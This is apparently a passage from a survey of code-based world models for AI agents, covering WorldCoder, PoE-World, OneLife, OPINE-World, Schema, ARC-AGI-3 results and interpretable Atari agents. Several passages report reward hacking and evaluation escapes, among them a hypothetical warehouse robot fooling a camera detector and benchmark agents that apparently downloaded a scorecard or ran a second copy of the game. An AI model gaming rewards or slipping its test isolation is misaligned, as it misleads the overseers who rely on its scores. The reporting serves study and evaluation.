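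The reward function was often wrong at the first attempt. Tang and colleagues tested a version that simply prompted GPT-4 for a reward function whenever the goal changed, and it followed new instructions poorly. The optimism condition helps because it rejects a reward function that no plan can satisfy. However, it accepts one that rewards the wrong outcome if the agent can reach it, as with the "any shelf" function above. Correcting this requires real rewards from the environment. A game supplies these automatically, but in a warehouse they would come from a detector or a person, and the learned function would reproduce any errors in them.

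The published learning record from MiniGrid contains a real example. The goal was to pick up a green box, and the agent had so far only turned on the spot. GPT-4 wrote a reward function that gave 1 point for each step closer to the box and 100 for picking it up, with a penalty of 0.01 for moves that made no progress. The function fitted every recorded transition, but an agent could have earned almost a point every two moves by stepping back and forth. A comment in the code described the final reward as being for the green box, but the code checked only that the agent was carrying something green, so a green key would also have earned 100 points. The next version gave the reward only for carrying a green box, which was correct.

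Reward functions written before the agent has received any reward are, by design, partly invented. For the goal "open the door with the key", the optimism condition might lead to a reward for touching the key, because treating this as success lets the agent make progress. An auditor reading the program at that stage needs to know that its stated objective may be an aid to exploration.

### Many small rules and games of chance

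WorldCoder uses a single program that must get all of the environment's rules right. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (Dainese, Merler and colleagues, 2024) also uses a single program, but starts from recorded transitions. According to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a language model edits a class called `Environment`, and a search procedure selects the versions that best explain the recordings. Such a program becomes hard to find as the world gets more complicated.

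Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, instead combine hundreds of small programs, each covering one regularity, such as that touching a skull kills the player. Each program i gives a probability p_i for the next observation o′, based on the history h and the action a. The model multiplies these together, with a learned weight θ_i as the exponent:

```
p(o′ | h, a)  ∝  Π over i of  p_i(o′ | h, a)^θ_i
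```

The system fits the weights to the recorded data and deletes programs whose weights fall too low. A program that doesn't mention a property treats all of that property's values as equally likely, so it doesn't affect the prediction for that property.

Someone who has read the model's rules but not their weights cannot tell what it predicts. Suppose one rule gives a 90% probability that a player at the edge of a platform will fall, and another gives 20%. If the first has weight 2 and the second weight 1, the combined probability of a fall is about 95%. If the weights are swapped, it is 36%.

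Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested PoE-World on two Atari games, starting from demonstrations of under 1,000 frames. In Pong it lost by about 12 points on average, compared with 17 for WorldCoder and nearly 21 for random play. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent won by 17 points after 20 million steps. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a platform game where rewards are rare, PoE-World was the only tested method to earn any reward, which it did by collecting a key. Its planning succeeded in 5 of 9 attempts on the original level and 4 of 9 on a rearranged level, without a new demonstration. It predicted the whole next observation correctly on only 31% of random frames from the original level, so a model can be useful for planning while getting many details wrong.

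Its program for *Montezuma's Revenge* had more than 4,000 lines. WorldCoder's had fewer than 100, but it let the player fly around the map and included bullets that are not in the game. A person could probably have spotted both errors in a few minutes. The more accurate model is much harder to check, because that means reading more than 4,000 lines with a weight attached to each rule.

OneLife, built by Khan and colleagues, adds an explicit precondition to every rule. For instance, a rule about player movement applies only when the action is a move, and it predicts only the player's position. To work out what happens in a situation, a reader can ignore the rules whose preconditions are false. The learning procedure likewise adjusts only the weights of rules that applied.

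OneLife was tested in Crafter-OO, a version of a survival game in which zombies and other creatures move partly at random. An exact replay check doesn't work there, because a rule that gives a zombie a 5% chance of moving right may be correct even when the zombie moves right. OneLife instead lowers the weight of rules that repeatedly give low probabilities to the events observed. It had a single episode to learn from, without rewards or goals, and could not restart if the player died.

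Khan and colleagues then measured how highly each model ranked the true next state among altered, impossible ones. The score is 1 if the true state comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. OneLife scored better than PoE-World on 16 of 23 game mechanics, though a higher score does not mean that OneLife's rule for a mechanic was correct. The learner could also see the game's complete state. OneLife learns no reward function, so the objective has to come from outside. Khan and colleagues supplied goals and showed that simulating several strategies in the learned model could identify the better ones for those goals.

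### Why a program can pass the replay check and still be wrong

Many programs can reproduce the same record. The extreme case is a lookup table of the recorded transitions, which passes the replay check but contains no rules that would apply to a new situation.

*PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) builds a partial safeguard into the learning process. It learns a program from recorded sessions in seven text environments, including AlfWorld, the word game Wordle and a simulated web shop. The text may leave out important facts, such as what a closed drawer contains, so the program maintains a belief about the hidden state. It updates this belief for each action, predicts the next text, and then corrects the belief using the actual text. After a failed prediction, a language model proposes a repair to the program. In one maze, for example, the program lost track of the visible walls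 whenever a move was blocked. The system accepts a repair only if it improves predictions on a separate set of validation sessions, and it reserves a further set for the final test.

An agent that used these programs to look one step ahead succeeded in an average of 76.4% of tasks across the seven environments. This was the best result of the code-based methods tested, and the predictions required no language-model calls. When Bai and colleagues added a memory for exact phrases, the predicted text became more accurate but the agent's decisions got worse, because much of the wording doesn't affect which action is best.

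Some systems use a weaker check. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes an agent that commits an update only if the new code runs with its current object definitions. This check should catch a misspelt field name, but both faulty warehouse functions would run without errors.

Validation sessions test a program only on the kinds of situation they contain. If a program predicts 1,000 randomly chosen transitions without a mistake, we can be about 95% confident that its error rate on similar transitions is below 0.3%. Even errors that rare add up over a long plan, much as wrong detector readings do. The planner may also take the agent into situations quite different from those in the recorded sessions. Because it searches for routes that the program predicts will succeed, it can select routes where the program wrongly predicts success, as with Taylor's mistranslated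 histories.

The final MiniGrid program that Tang and colleagues published still contains errors, even though learning succeeded. It treats lava as an obstacle, like a wall, whereas in the real game the agent can walk into lava, which ends the episode. It also lets the agent pick lava up, because its list of fixed objects includes only doors and walls. The task was to fetch a box from behind a locked door, with no lava anywhere, so no recorded transition could contradict these rules. Another rule compares a door's colour with that of the object the agent is carrying without checking that it is carrying anything, so the program crashes if the agent tries a door empty-handed. These errors did not affect the box task, but they could matter a great deal if someone reused the program on a level with lava.

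The replay check also depends on grounding, because it compares predictions with the recorded state. If a detector always reports parcels on shelf 2 as being on shelf 3, a program that reproduces the mistake will pass. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to patch the object detector by hand for each of their two games, which they say made testing the full set of Atari games infeasible.

### What "human-readable" has been shown to mean

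Papers in this area often describe such programs as readable. *Code World Model* (2026) calls rules written as code "inspectable, testable, and revisable", and Tang and colleagues call their Sokoban program "human-understandable". This is true in a limited sense, since anyone can open the file, run it on a chosen case and change a line. Li and colleagues add that the same code gives the same prediction each time, which makes a fault easier to reproduce. But the results above don't measure how well people find errors or predict what the program will do, so the papers mostly assert this kind of readability without testing it.

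The published programs vary in how well their names and comments describe the code. The Sokoban rules are short and accurately commented, and a patient reader who knows a little Python can follow them. Other programs have misleading names. According to its comment, the MiniGrid function `check_no_obstacle_between` makes sure that no wall or door is in the way. When the program calls it, the loop that should do the checking runs zero times, so the result is always that the way is clear. This is harmless because the two squares are adjacent, but a reader who trusted the name would think the program checks for obstacles. In the AlfWorld program, `move_and_pickup` is described as moving the agent to the object, but it doesn't move the agent.

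The closest thing to a test with human readers used PDDL, a formal language that describes actions by their preconditions and effects, much like the warehouse rules for `Place`. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write models of 41 actions for a household robot, a delivery problem and a tyre-changing problem. Graduate students who knew PDDL found 59 errors in the models, 53 of them in the household model. Three of the 59 were syntax errors, and the rest were factual errors, mostly missing preconditions or effects. For example, GPT-4's rule for picking up an object didn't require that nothing be stacked on top of it, although GPT-4 already had the predicates to express this.

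The students explained the factual errors in plain English, with messages such as "there is a missing effect: the item is no longer pickupable after being mashed". GPT-4 corrected all 56 after 59 messages. Two of the extra messages were needed because GPT-4 had introduced new errors. Correcting the errors took little effort, but finding them in models with more than 400 parameters and conditions probably took more, and the message count does not measure that work. The students also decided what counted as correct, so the total leaves out any errors they missed.

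Guan and colleagues intend GPT-4 to translate the models into English for users who can't read PDDL. But their error counts come from experts, and in the study by Siu and colleagues, rewriting formulas as English did not significantly help people judge them. Researchers could test the idea fairly by giving ordinary users the translated household model and counting how many of the 53 errors they find.

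With the corrected models, a standard planner found valid plans for 95% of household tasks and all delivery tasks, while GPT-4 planning alone found them for 15% of household tasks and no delivery tasks. These tests assumed perfect grounding, and the few failures came from GPT-4's translation of the user's instructions into formal goals. Some plans were valid but odd, such as one that put an unused knife on a toaster, which the goal did not rule out. Some household instructions also specified an order, such as a fork before a plate, which the model had no predicates to express.

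## Coding agents in ARC-AGI-3: when objects and goals must be discovered

WorldCoder received its objects from the environment and its goals as sentences, so it only had to learn the rules. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, supplies neither objects nor goals. The agent sees a grid of coloured cells and has a handful of actions. It must find out by playing what the objects are, what the actions do and how to win. To build a structured model of such a game, it has to write its own ontology and goal predicate.

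### The games and their score

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) describes the public part of ARC-AGI-3 as 25 games with 183 levels. The organisers keep 55 semi-private games for their own tests and another 55 private ones for competitions. Every game has a 64 by 64 grid and up to seven actions, and later levels combine the mechanics into harder puzzles.

In the public game ft09, for example, some squares are answers, and clicking one changes its colour to the next in a fixed sequence. Other squares are instructions that encode the colour each neighbouring answer should have. The player wins when all the answers match the instructions, but isn't told this goal or which squares are which.

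The score, relative human action efficiency (RHAE), compares the agent with people playing for the first time. Let h be the number of actions in the human baseline for a level and a the number the agent took:

```
level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)   if the agent completes the level, otherwise 0
game score  = average of the level scores, weighted by level number,
              but no more than the weighted share of levels completed
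```

An agent that completes the first five of six levels at the human pace scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5)/21, or 71%. If it takes twice as many actions on each, it scores 18%. The benchmark score is the average over games. Only actions in the real game count, and the agent may run any number of simulations, so a good model of the game can raise the score considerably.

### How OPINE-World finds what its ontology lacks

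*OPINE-World* (July 2026) describes an agent, built on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8, that keeps three descriptions of a game. Notes in plain English hold provisional objects and half-formed ideas, such as that a colour may affect how an object behaves. A Bayesian record counts the outcomes of each action the agent tries on each type of object. Python code holds the parts precise enough to run: the grounding function, the transition function, the reward function and a planner.

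The code has to pass a replay check, as in WorldCoder. The check compares the predicted colour of each cell with the recorded one, because this agent invents its own objects and could otherwise pass by inventing ones that are easy to predict. The comparison may leave out a timer bar, but only if the bar is a strip at most two cells wide. The system also rejects code that refers to the file of recorded moves, which blocks the simplest kind of lookup table.

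The Bayesian record is there to find missing distinctions. It groups observations by object type, action and surroundings. For each group, it estimates the probability q(e) of every kind of effect e and then measures how mixed the effects are:

```
q(e) = (1 + count of e) / (m + n)
η    = H(q) / log m,     where H(q) = − Σ q(e) log q(e)
```

Here n is the number of observations in the group and m is the number of kinds of effect. The 1 gives each kind of effect one imaginary observation. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and dividing it by log m puts η on a scale from 0 to 1.

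Suppose the player has pressed "right" ten times. Six times the player moved, and four times nothing happened. With two kinds of effect, the estimated probabilities are 7/12 and 5/12, and η is 0.98. The games contain no chance, so the same action in the same situation cannot have two results. The agent's description of the situation must have left something out. In this case it is whether there is a wall to the player's right, and adding a variable `blocked_right` separates the two results:

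| Group | Moved | Stayed | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| All presses of "right" | 6 | 4 | 0.98 |
| `blocked_right` is false | 6 | 0 | 0.54 |
| `blocked_right` is true | 0 | 4 | 0.65 |

The average for the two new groups, weighted by size, is 0.59. The remainder is due to the small number of observations and would shrink with more. The system accepts a proposed variable of this kind if it lowers η by at least 0.05 and if at least one of the new groups has three or more observations, 95% of which show the same effect. The language model then has evidence for adding the variable to the code.

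The system multiplies η by n to choose which groups to try to split. The ten presses score 9.8, while an action tried only once would score 0.9 despite being almost as uncertain. The agent chooses its next experiments with a separate ranking that gives priority to actions with mixed effects and to rarely tried actions. SkillWrapper also looks for a new predicate when outcomes conflict, but OPINE-World uses the conflict to decide what to do next as well.

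A high η can have several causes, and the value alone does not show which one applies. The agent may have put two different kinds of object under one type, lost track of which object is which between frames, or missed a hidden state. In a game with random events, like the one OneLife learned, mixed effects might just be chance. η can also stay low when a variable is missing, because the missing variable produces no mixed effects until the agent meets a case where it matters. In one run on the game g50t, the model's rule was that pressing a plate moves a gate permanently. The correct rule is that each press moves the gate to its other position. Both rules fitted the record of levels 2 and 3, which contained no double press, and a double press on level 5 showed that the model's rule was wrong. The notes kept the old rule along with the observation that refuted it, and an auditor would want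 to see both.

### What the Bayesian record adds

OPINE-World completed 20 of the 25 public games and scored 78.40%. The paper *OPINE-World* reports a score of 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 on its own, but the gap overstates how much the modelling contributes. Zeng and colleagues list 1.5% as the model's score on the semi-private games, so the two scores may not cover the same games. They also tested the model on the public games in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which lets it keep notes and run programs. There it scored 45.4%.

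Removing the Bayesian record, a more informative test, lowered the score by 20.24 points to 58.16%, and the agent completed 12 games. Without the record, the agent often kept rearranging familiar objects and never tried the one that mattered. More exploration alone did not help. In a comparison limited to 400 actions per game, the full system scored 66.0%, the version without the record 53.0%, and a version that sometimes explored random objects instead 39.5%. The record could also distract the agent, as in the game tr87, where the agent spent actions on an uncertainty irrelevant to winning.

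Programs that passed the replay check still had many wrong rules. In five runs on g50t, the full system wrote programs from the same 757 recorded actions. On average, these programs correctly predicted the complete next state for 83.9% of 100,000 transitions from random play. Without the plain-English notes, the average was 66.9%, although results varied a lot between runs. The version without notes also had more accepted state variables, so more predicates do not necessarily make a better ontology.

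Another experiment bears on how easy such models are to correct. When the experimenters changed the direction in which the doors in g50t slide, the full system repaired its program by changing about 5 lines on average, while a version that had to put all its rules into one function changed 314 lines. But the language model made these repairs, and the experiment didn't test whether a person could have found the right 5 lines in a program of about 1,000 lines.

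### Schema and the rule that no recorded move revealed

Schema (September 2026) is a harness, software that gives a language model tools and a memory. The language model writes a program that predicts the next picture and whether the level will end. It can run this program on all recorded moves, search it for a route to any target it chooses, and submit a sequence of moves. The harness carries out the moves one at a time and cancels the rest of the plan at the first wrong prediction.

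With Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, Schema scored 99.2%. It completed all 25 public games using 57% as many actions as the human baseline. The same model in Claude Code scored 58.7% and completed 14 games.

The published traces include a program that passed its checks but lacked a rule. In the game LS20, the player carries a key that must match the goal in shape and colour. On level 3, the program had correctly reproduced the 138 moves made so far. It then predicted that the key would stay orange after the next move, but the key turned blue. The program had no rule for an object in the level that changes the key's colour. After the language model added the rule, the program reproduced all 139 moves. Someone reading the program before the key changed colour would have found nothing that contradicted the record. They would have had to look at the game itself to suspect a missing rule.

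An earlier level of LS20 shows the harm such an omission can do when nothing interrupts the plan. The player has limited energy and refills it at yellow stations, each of which works only once. In a run without step-by-step checking, the program treated the stations as reusable, and the agent committed to a 43-move plan that included returning to a used one. On the first move, the player left a station and it vanished, although the program had predicted that it would stay. This exposed the mistake, but the agent carried out the other 42 moves anyway and ran out of energy.

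Replay checks can catch repairs that break something else, although they can't expose a mistake that no recorded move has tested. In the game AR25, a version of the agent without these checks revised its program to recognise a selected piece on level 3. The revised program got only 1 of the 16 recorded moves on level 1 right, while the old one had got all 16 right.

Zeng and colleagues measured the value of each component using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games with the longest human baselines. The full system scored 72.9%. The score fell to 62.3% without the replay check, 59.2% without the planning tools, and 58.8% when a model written in prose replaced the program. It fell the most, to 52.4%, without step-by-step checking, which compares each real outcome with a prediction.

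These differences may be less reliable than they look. The same system with the same model averaged 72.9% in the component tests but 84.8% on the same ten games in the main evaluation, based on the per-game scores that Zeng and colleagues list. Chance or a change in settings may have caused this 12-point gap, which is about as large as some of the effects the tests are meant to measure.

### Whether the model has to be code

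Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, had already tested an agent that combined planning with a world model in Python, exact replay checks and repeated simplification of the code. It scored 58.12% with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 41.29% with the older GPT-5.4. The agent used all these methods together, so it is unclear from the scores which of them helped.

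A second study, Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, separated them in July. All four versions of the agent worked in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and could run Python whenever they liked. One had to maintain a description of the game in text. Another also had to maintain an executable model and planning code. A further version received regular prompts to simplify that code, and the last one added fixed interfaces, templates and programs for exact replay checks. Each version played the 25 public games once with each combination of model and reasoning effort, which sets how much reasoning the model does. The scores were as follows:

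| Model and effort | Text | Executable | With simplification | With verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |

With GPT-5.5, the text version beat the plain executable one at both levels of reasoning effort. The verified version scored highest in every row, though once by less than a point, and it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many weighted tokens as the text version. Using a stronger model or more reasoning often made a bigger difference than switching versions.

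Rodionov then tried the newer GPT-5.6 Sol on updated versions of the text and verified agents. At maximum effort, both completed all 183 levels. The verified agent scored 98.77%, compared with 95.97% for the text agent, but its weighted token use was more than three times as high. An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore finish the public games without maintaining an executable model, although having one still saved actions.

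This seems to conflict with Schema, where replacing code with prose lowered the score by 14 points, but different test conditions may explain part of the discrepancy. Zeng and colleagues ran their component tests with Claude Opus 4.8 on ten long games, where there was more room to lose points. Rodionov's averages include easier games, whose rules a strong model can often work out without maintaining a simulator. Rodionov's text agent could also write a short program whenever it needed one, so the comparison tested the requirement to maintain an executable model, not access to code.

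The two studies also tested different kinds of checking. Schema enforces the comparison after every move, and removing it hurt performance the most. Rodionov's verified agent had a program that could make the same comparison, but the prompts never mentioned the program. The July study therefore provides little evidence about the component that mattered most in Schema.

Comparing the studies suggests that instructions also matter a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol, run in Codex at maximum effort, scored 62.3% as Zeng and colleagues' baseline and 95.97% as Rodionov's text agent. Neither agent had to maintain an executable model, but Rodionov's controller instructed its agent to keep a written description of the game, explain each failed attempt before trying again, and look for overlooked evidence when stuck. Other differences between the set-ups may have contributed to the gap. Even so, some of Schema's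 lead over its baselines may come from practices like these, which an agent can follow in prose.

Zeng and colleagues' results on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, also suggest that structure matters less when the model can reason for longer. At medium effort, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won an average of 19.3 of 21 games with Schema and 8.7 without it. At maximum effort, it averaged 20.3 with Schema and 18.0 without it, although the score with Schema had little room left to rise.

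Code may have a larger advantage in long tasks. In MazeBench, a world of 256 connected rooms, Schema learned around action 2,600 that the player slides across ice until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, it used the same movement code to plan a 38-move route through a new ice maze, and every prediction along the route was correct. After about 20,000 actions, its program had 2,012 lines, while a version that used prose had 6,133 lines of notes, so an auditor would have less to read but would need to know Python.

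### What scores on the public games can show

All the scores for OPINE-World, Schema and Rodionov's agents come from the public games. The benchmark's organisers intend these games as an easier demonstration set and keep the hidden games for claims about generalisation. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, so their training data may have included material about those games.

A coding agent may also find help outside the game. In an early set-up with weaker isolation, one of Rodionov's agents appears to have downloaded a scorecard or similar material from the web, and another appears to have started a second copy of the game. An agent that can try moves on a copy doesn't need to learn a world model. Rodionov discarded those results and closed the gaps in the isolation, but warns that a model might still recognise a public game by sight.

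Scores on the hidden games have risen quickly. Zeng and colleagues report that, as of September 2026, the organisers' results on the semi-private set were 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, or 99.9% for Astra in a harness adapted to its provider. It is hard to say how much an agent's design contributes to its score on the public games, since newer models do far better even without that design.

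### When the inferred goal is wrong

OPINE-World's planner starts aiming for rewards only after the agent has completed a first level, because until then it has no example of a win. The agent describes the goal in words and then turns it into a predicate over its own objects. For a simplified version of LS20, the predicate might be:

```
goal(s) = there is a player p and a door d such that
          at_door(p, d) and not locked(d)
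```

The system keeps such a predicate only while it matches every recorded reward. A predicate that is too broad is usually easy to refute. In the game sp80, the agent believed that it would win by filling all the cups. It planned a sequence of moves that it predicted would fill all three. The cups filled, but the reward was 0. The agent concluded in its log that filling the cups was not the winning condition, and noted that it had not run out of moves. Because the transition function and the goal were separate, the agent could tell that its prediction had been right and its goal wrong. It later completed the game with the maximum score.

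The agent does not always learn from a refuted goal. In the game cn04, the version without the Bayesian record acted on the hypothesis that it had to join certain pieces in a particular way. At step 928 it noted that it had done exactly that and received no reward, but by step 972 it had joined the pieces the same way again.

A predicate that is too narrow can go uncorrected much longer. Suppose a game rewards the player for reaching an unlocked door, but in every win so far the player was also carrying a coin. A goal that requires both fits all the rewards so far. The agent will fetch a coin on every level and keep winning, so nothing contradicts the extra condition unless the agent reaches an unlocked door without a coin. Fetching the coin wastes a few actions, and the agent may lose a whole level if there is no coin. A reader who knows the game could delete the condition immediately.

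New levels can also force the agent to regroup its objects and restate its goal in the new terms. This is a small version of de Blanc's ontological crisis, except that the agent can check the restated goal against the next reward.

That test works in a game because the reward defines winning. In the warehouse, the reward comes from a detector that the robot can fool. An agent that found the camera trick before making any real delivery might infer that the goal is to hold the parcel in front of the camera. That predicate would fit every reward so far, so the agent would have no reason to look for another. A person reading the predicate would probably see the mistake immediately, if the agent had given it a name they could understand.

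## Pong agents with named objects: a flaw found, and what remained

A coding agent that invents its own objects may give them names that nobody else understands. Designers can avoid this by choosing the vocabulary themselves. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues did this for agents that play Atari video games. By inspecting one of these agents, they found what they describe as a previously unknown flaw in how agents learn to play Pong.

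SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents) have a structured state but no transition function or planner. They learn a policy, so the parts people can read are the agent's description of the present situation and the rules that turn that description into an action.

### From pictures to objects to actions

A SCoBot chooses each action in three steps:

```
recent frames  --detector-->       objects and their properties
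objects        --fixed formulas--> relations between objects
relations      --decision tree-->  action
```

The detector lists the objects on the screen with their class, size, colour, orientation, and current and previous positions. Delfosse and colleagues avoided most of the difficulty of grounding by using OCAtari, a tool that reads the objects from the console's memory. They also simulated a worse detector, which missed 5% of objects and shifted positions by a few pixels. With that detector, a version of the agent that used a neural network instead of the decision tree still learned about as well in every game except Kangaroo.

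People write the formulas for the relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one. Reinforcement learning then trains a small neural network to choose actions based on these relations. After training, an algorithm called VIPER converts the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests. In one state of the game Skiing, for example, the tree's output was to go right because the skier's signed distance to the left flag was more than 15 pixels.

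People can edit each layer. They can delete an object or a property, delete a relation or stop it from applying to a certain pair of objects, and remove actions that have no use in the game. They can also add a reward written in terms of the relations:

```
extra reward = Σ over relations g of  α_g · g
```

The person sets each weight α_g, which determines how much the agent gains or loses from that relation. In tests on nine games, SCoBots scored roughly as well as or better than deep agents, which use a neural network to choose actions directly from the pixels.

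### What the Pong agent relied on

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and the first to reach 21 points wins. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each point it wins and −1 for each it loses, so its total reward for a game is between −21 and 21. A SCoBot trained without human edits averaged 17.2. The deep agent averaged 16.4, a human player 14.6 and random play −20.7.

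Judging by these scores, nothing was wrong with the SCoBot. But when Delfosse and colleagues followed its decision tree for a particular state, they found that the choice depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The agent was largely ignoring the ball. In simplified form, its rule was:

```
if the enemy's paddle is above the player's paddle:  move up
if the enemy's paddle is below the player's paddle:  move down
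```

Delfosse and colleagues then found that the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, with a small delay. They had a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames, and found a correlation of 0.996. An agent that lines up with the opponent's paddle is therefore nearly always in line with the ball too, and training rewards it for the points it wins either way. They suggest that the agent preferred the paddle because the ball flickers on the screen, although it is less clear why flicker would matter to an agent whose object positions come from memory.

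The reward was correct: it rewarded winning points, as the designers wanted, and the agent did win them. The flaw was that the policy relied on information that was reliable only while the opponent kept following the ball. Delfosse and colleagues compare this with the platform game CoinRun, where training levels always had a coin at the far end. Agents learned to run to the end of the level and missed the coin when experimenters moved it.

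To check their reading of the tree, they made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The scores of both SCoBots and deep agents dropped to about the level of random play. Importance maps, the usual tool for explaining deep agents, had not revealed the flaw. They highlight the parts of the picture that affect a decision, but they don't show how the agent uses each object. Here they had highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from sensible play.

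Hiding the opponent also produces a picture the agents have never seen, which might confuse them for other reasons. A fairer test leaves everything visible and changes only the opponent's behaviour, so that its paddle stops moving after it returns the ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran this test on several deep agents. Scores fell from 18 to −15 for agents trained with PPO and from 19 to −15 for those trained with DQN, both standard algorithms. The new opponent should be easier to beat, and people with a few minutes' practice improved slightly against it, from −15.2 to −12.2.

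To fix the flaw, the researchers deleted the opponent from the SCoBot's list of objects and retrained the agent. The new agent averaged 17.5 in the normal game and could also play when the opponent was invisible. It won by hitting steep shots that are hard to return, so it didn't need to see the other paddle.

Deleting only the distance between the paddles, while keeping the opponent, might not have worked. Delfosse and colleagues found that a neural network can work out such relations from the objects' positions, and SCoBots use a neural network during training. Another successful approach was to add a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. Beginners then hit a winning shot about 2.7 times as often, and the trained agents did not rely on the opponent.

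### When people edit the goal or the vocabulary

In Kangaroo, the reward was at fault. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to the top floor to rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Unedited SCoBots learned to punch monkeys and did not complete the level. After Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for climbing and for moving along each floor in the right direction, the agents reached the joey.

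Their first attempt to do the same in Skiing failed. The skier has to pass between pairs of flags, so they added a reward based on the horizontal distances to the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there. A second term that rewarded speed solved the problem, and the average score rose from −23,004 to −6,530, compared with −4,336 for a human. The designers had overlooked an easy way to satisfy the first reward, even though it fitted on one line and used two clearly named distances.

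Deleting things from the vocabulary can also lower an agent's score. For each game, Delfosse and colleagues removed the properties and relations they considered unimportant. In Boxing, the edited agent scored 69.0 and the unedited one 97.1, possibly because the deletions included the boxers' previous positions and every measure of speed, which left the agent with no direct information about movement. But in Seaquest, a submarine game, the edited agent did much better, with 2,411 points against 1,055.

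### Testing for shortcuts across many games

The Pong finding suggested that agents might use shortcuts in other games too. To test this, Blüml and colleagues built HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 variations on Atari games, made by changing values in the console's memory while the game runs. Most of the variations make a game simpler or change only its appearance, because a lower score on a harder game could just mean that the game is harder.

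They tested agents on 17 games and about 30 variations. The agents had trained only on the original games. For 15 of the games, about 130 people practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for another 15 minutes and a variation for 15 more. The participants improved on 13 of the 15 variations. They got slightly worse in BankHeist, where the variation adds police cars, and clearly worse in a new maze in MsPacman.

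The deep agents mostly got much worse. IMPALA, the most robust of them, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games. Blüml and colleagues then tried several agents that receive objects instead of the full picture. Two of these used masks: object masks blank out the background, while binary masks also drop the objects' colours and show only where the objects are. The following scores are for the original game and then the variation:

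| Variation | PPO on pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → 80 | 96 → 96 | −3 → −1 |
| Pong, opponent stops after its shot | 18 → −15 | 18 → 12 | 19 → 12 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 112 → 0 | 8,425 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |

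The colour change ruined the pixel agent's performance in Boxing but had little or no effect on the agents with masks. This is to be expected, because a list of objects stays the same when their colours change, as long as the detector still works. In Pong, the masks also prevented most of the drop in performance, even though these agents could see the opponent's paddle.

Masks did not help when other game dynamics changed. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a road. The agents with masks crossed about 33 times per game in heavy traffic but never crossed when all the cars stood still, even though crossing is then very easy. In Boxing, switching the boxers' positions hurt the agents with masks more than the pixel agent, which still scored 57, while the agents with object and binary masks scored −53 and −65.

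SCoBots, which have named relations as well as objects, were the most robust. Their scores fell by 20% overall, and by less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. These drops are relative to each agent's own normal score, so an agent with a small drop can still play badly. Agents can also become more robust without named variables. IMPALA works on pixels, yet its score fell only from 9 to 6 against the altered Pong opponent, and its average across all the variations stayed above that of expert human players.

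An inspector also can't tell from a large drop which shortcut an agent was using. The Freeway agents may have learned to time their moves by the traffic, or they may never have learned what to do when nothing moves. In Pong, the decision tree pointed to one variable, which made it possible to design a test for that variable and then a repair. The HackAtari results show that such problems are common, but finding the cause of each one would take a similar investigation.

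### When a variable holds more than its label

The repair in Pong worked because deleting the opponent also deleted the agent's information about the opponent's position. This depends on the remaining variables containing only what their labels describe. In a SCoBot, the vertical distance to the ball is the difference between two numbers from the console's memory, and training can't change how the agent calculates it. Many systems instead estimate such variables with a neural network, which makes the labels less trustworthy.

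Suppose a network estimates the distance to the ball from the picture, and the true distance is 12 pixels. It might return 12.3 when the opponent's paddle is high and 11.8 when it is low. Both estimates are accurate enough to pass a check, but the rest of the agent could learn to read the opponent's position from the decimals. Someone who deleted the opponent from the list of objects would wrongly think that the agent could no longer use that information.

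Researchers call this concept leakage and have studied it mainly in image classifiers. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts from a picture, such as "black wings", and then predicts the answer, such as the species of bird, from those concepts. Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ the network's value for it and Y the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage about the task as follows:

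```
I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)
```

I is mutual information, which measures how much information one variable contains about another. Leakage occurs when the network's value for a concept contains more information about the answer than the concept's true value would. A concept's value can also leak information about another concept, as in the example with the decimals.

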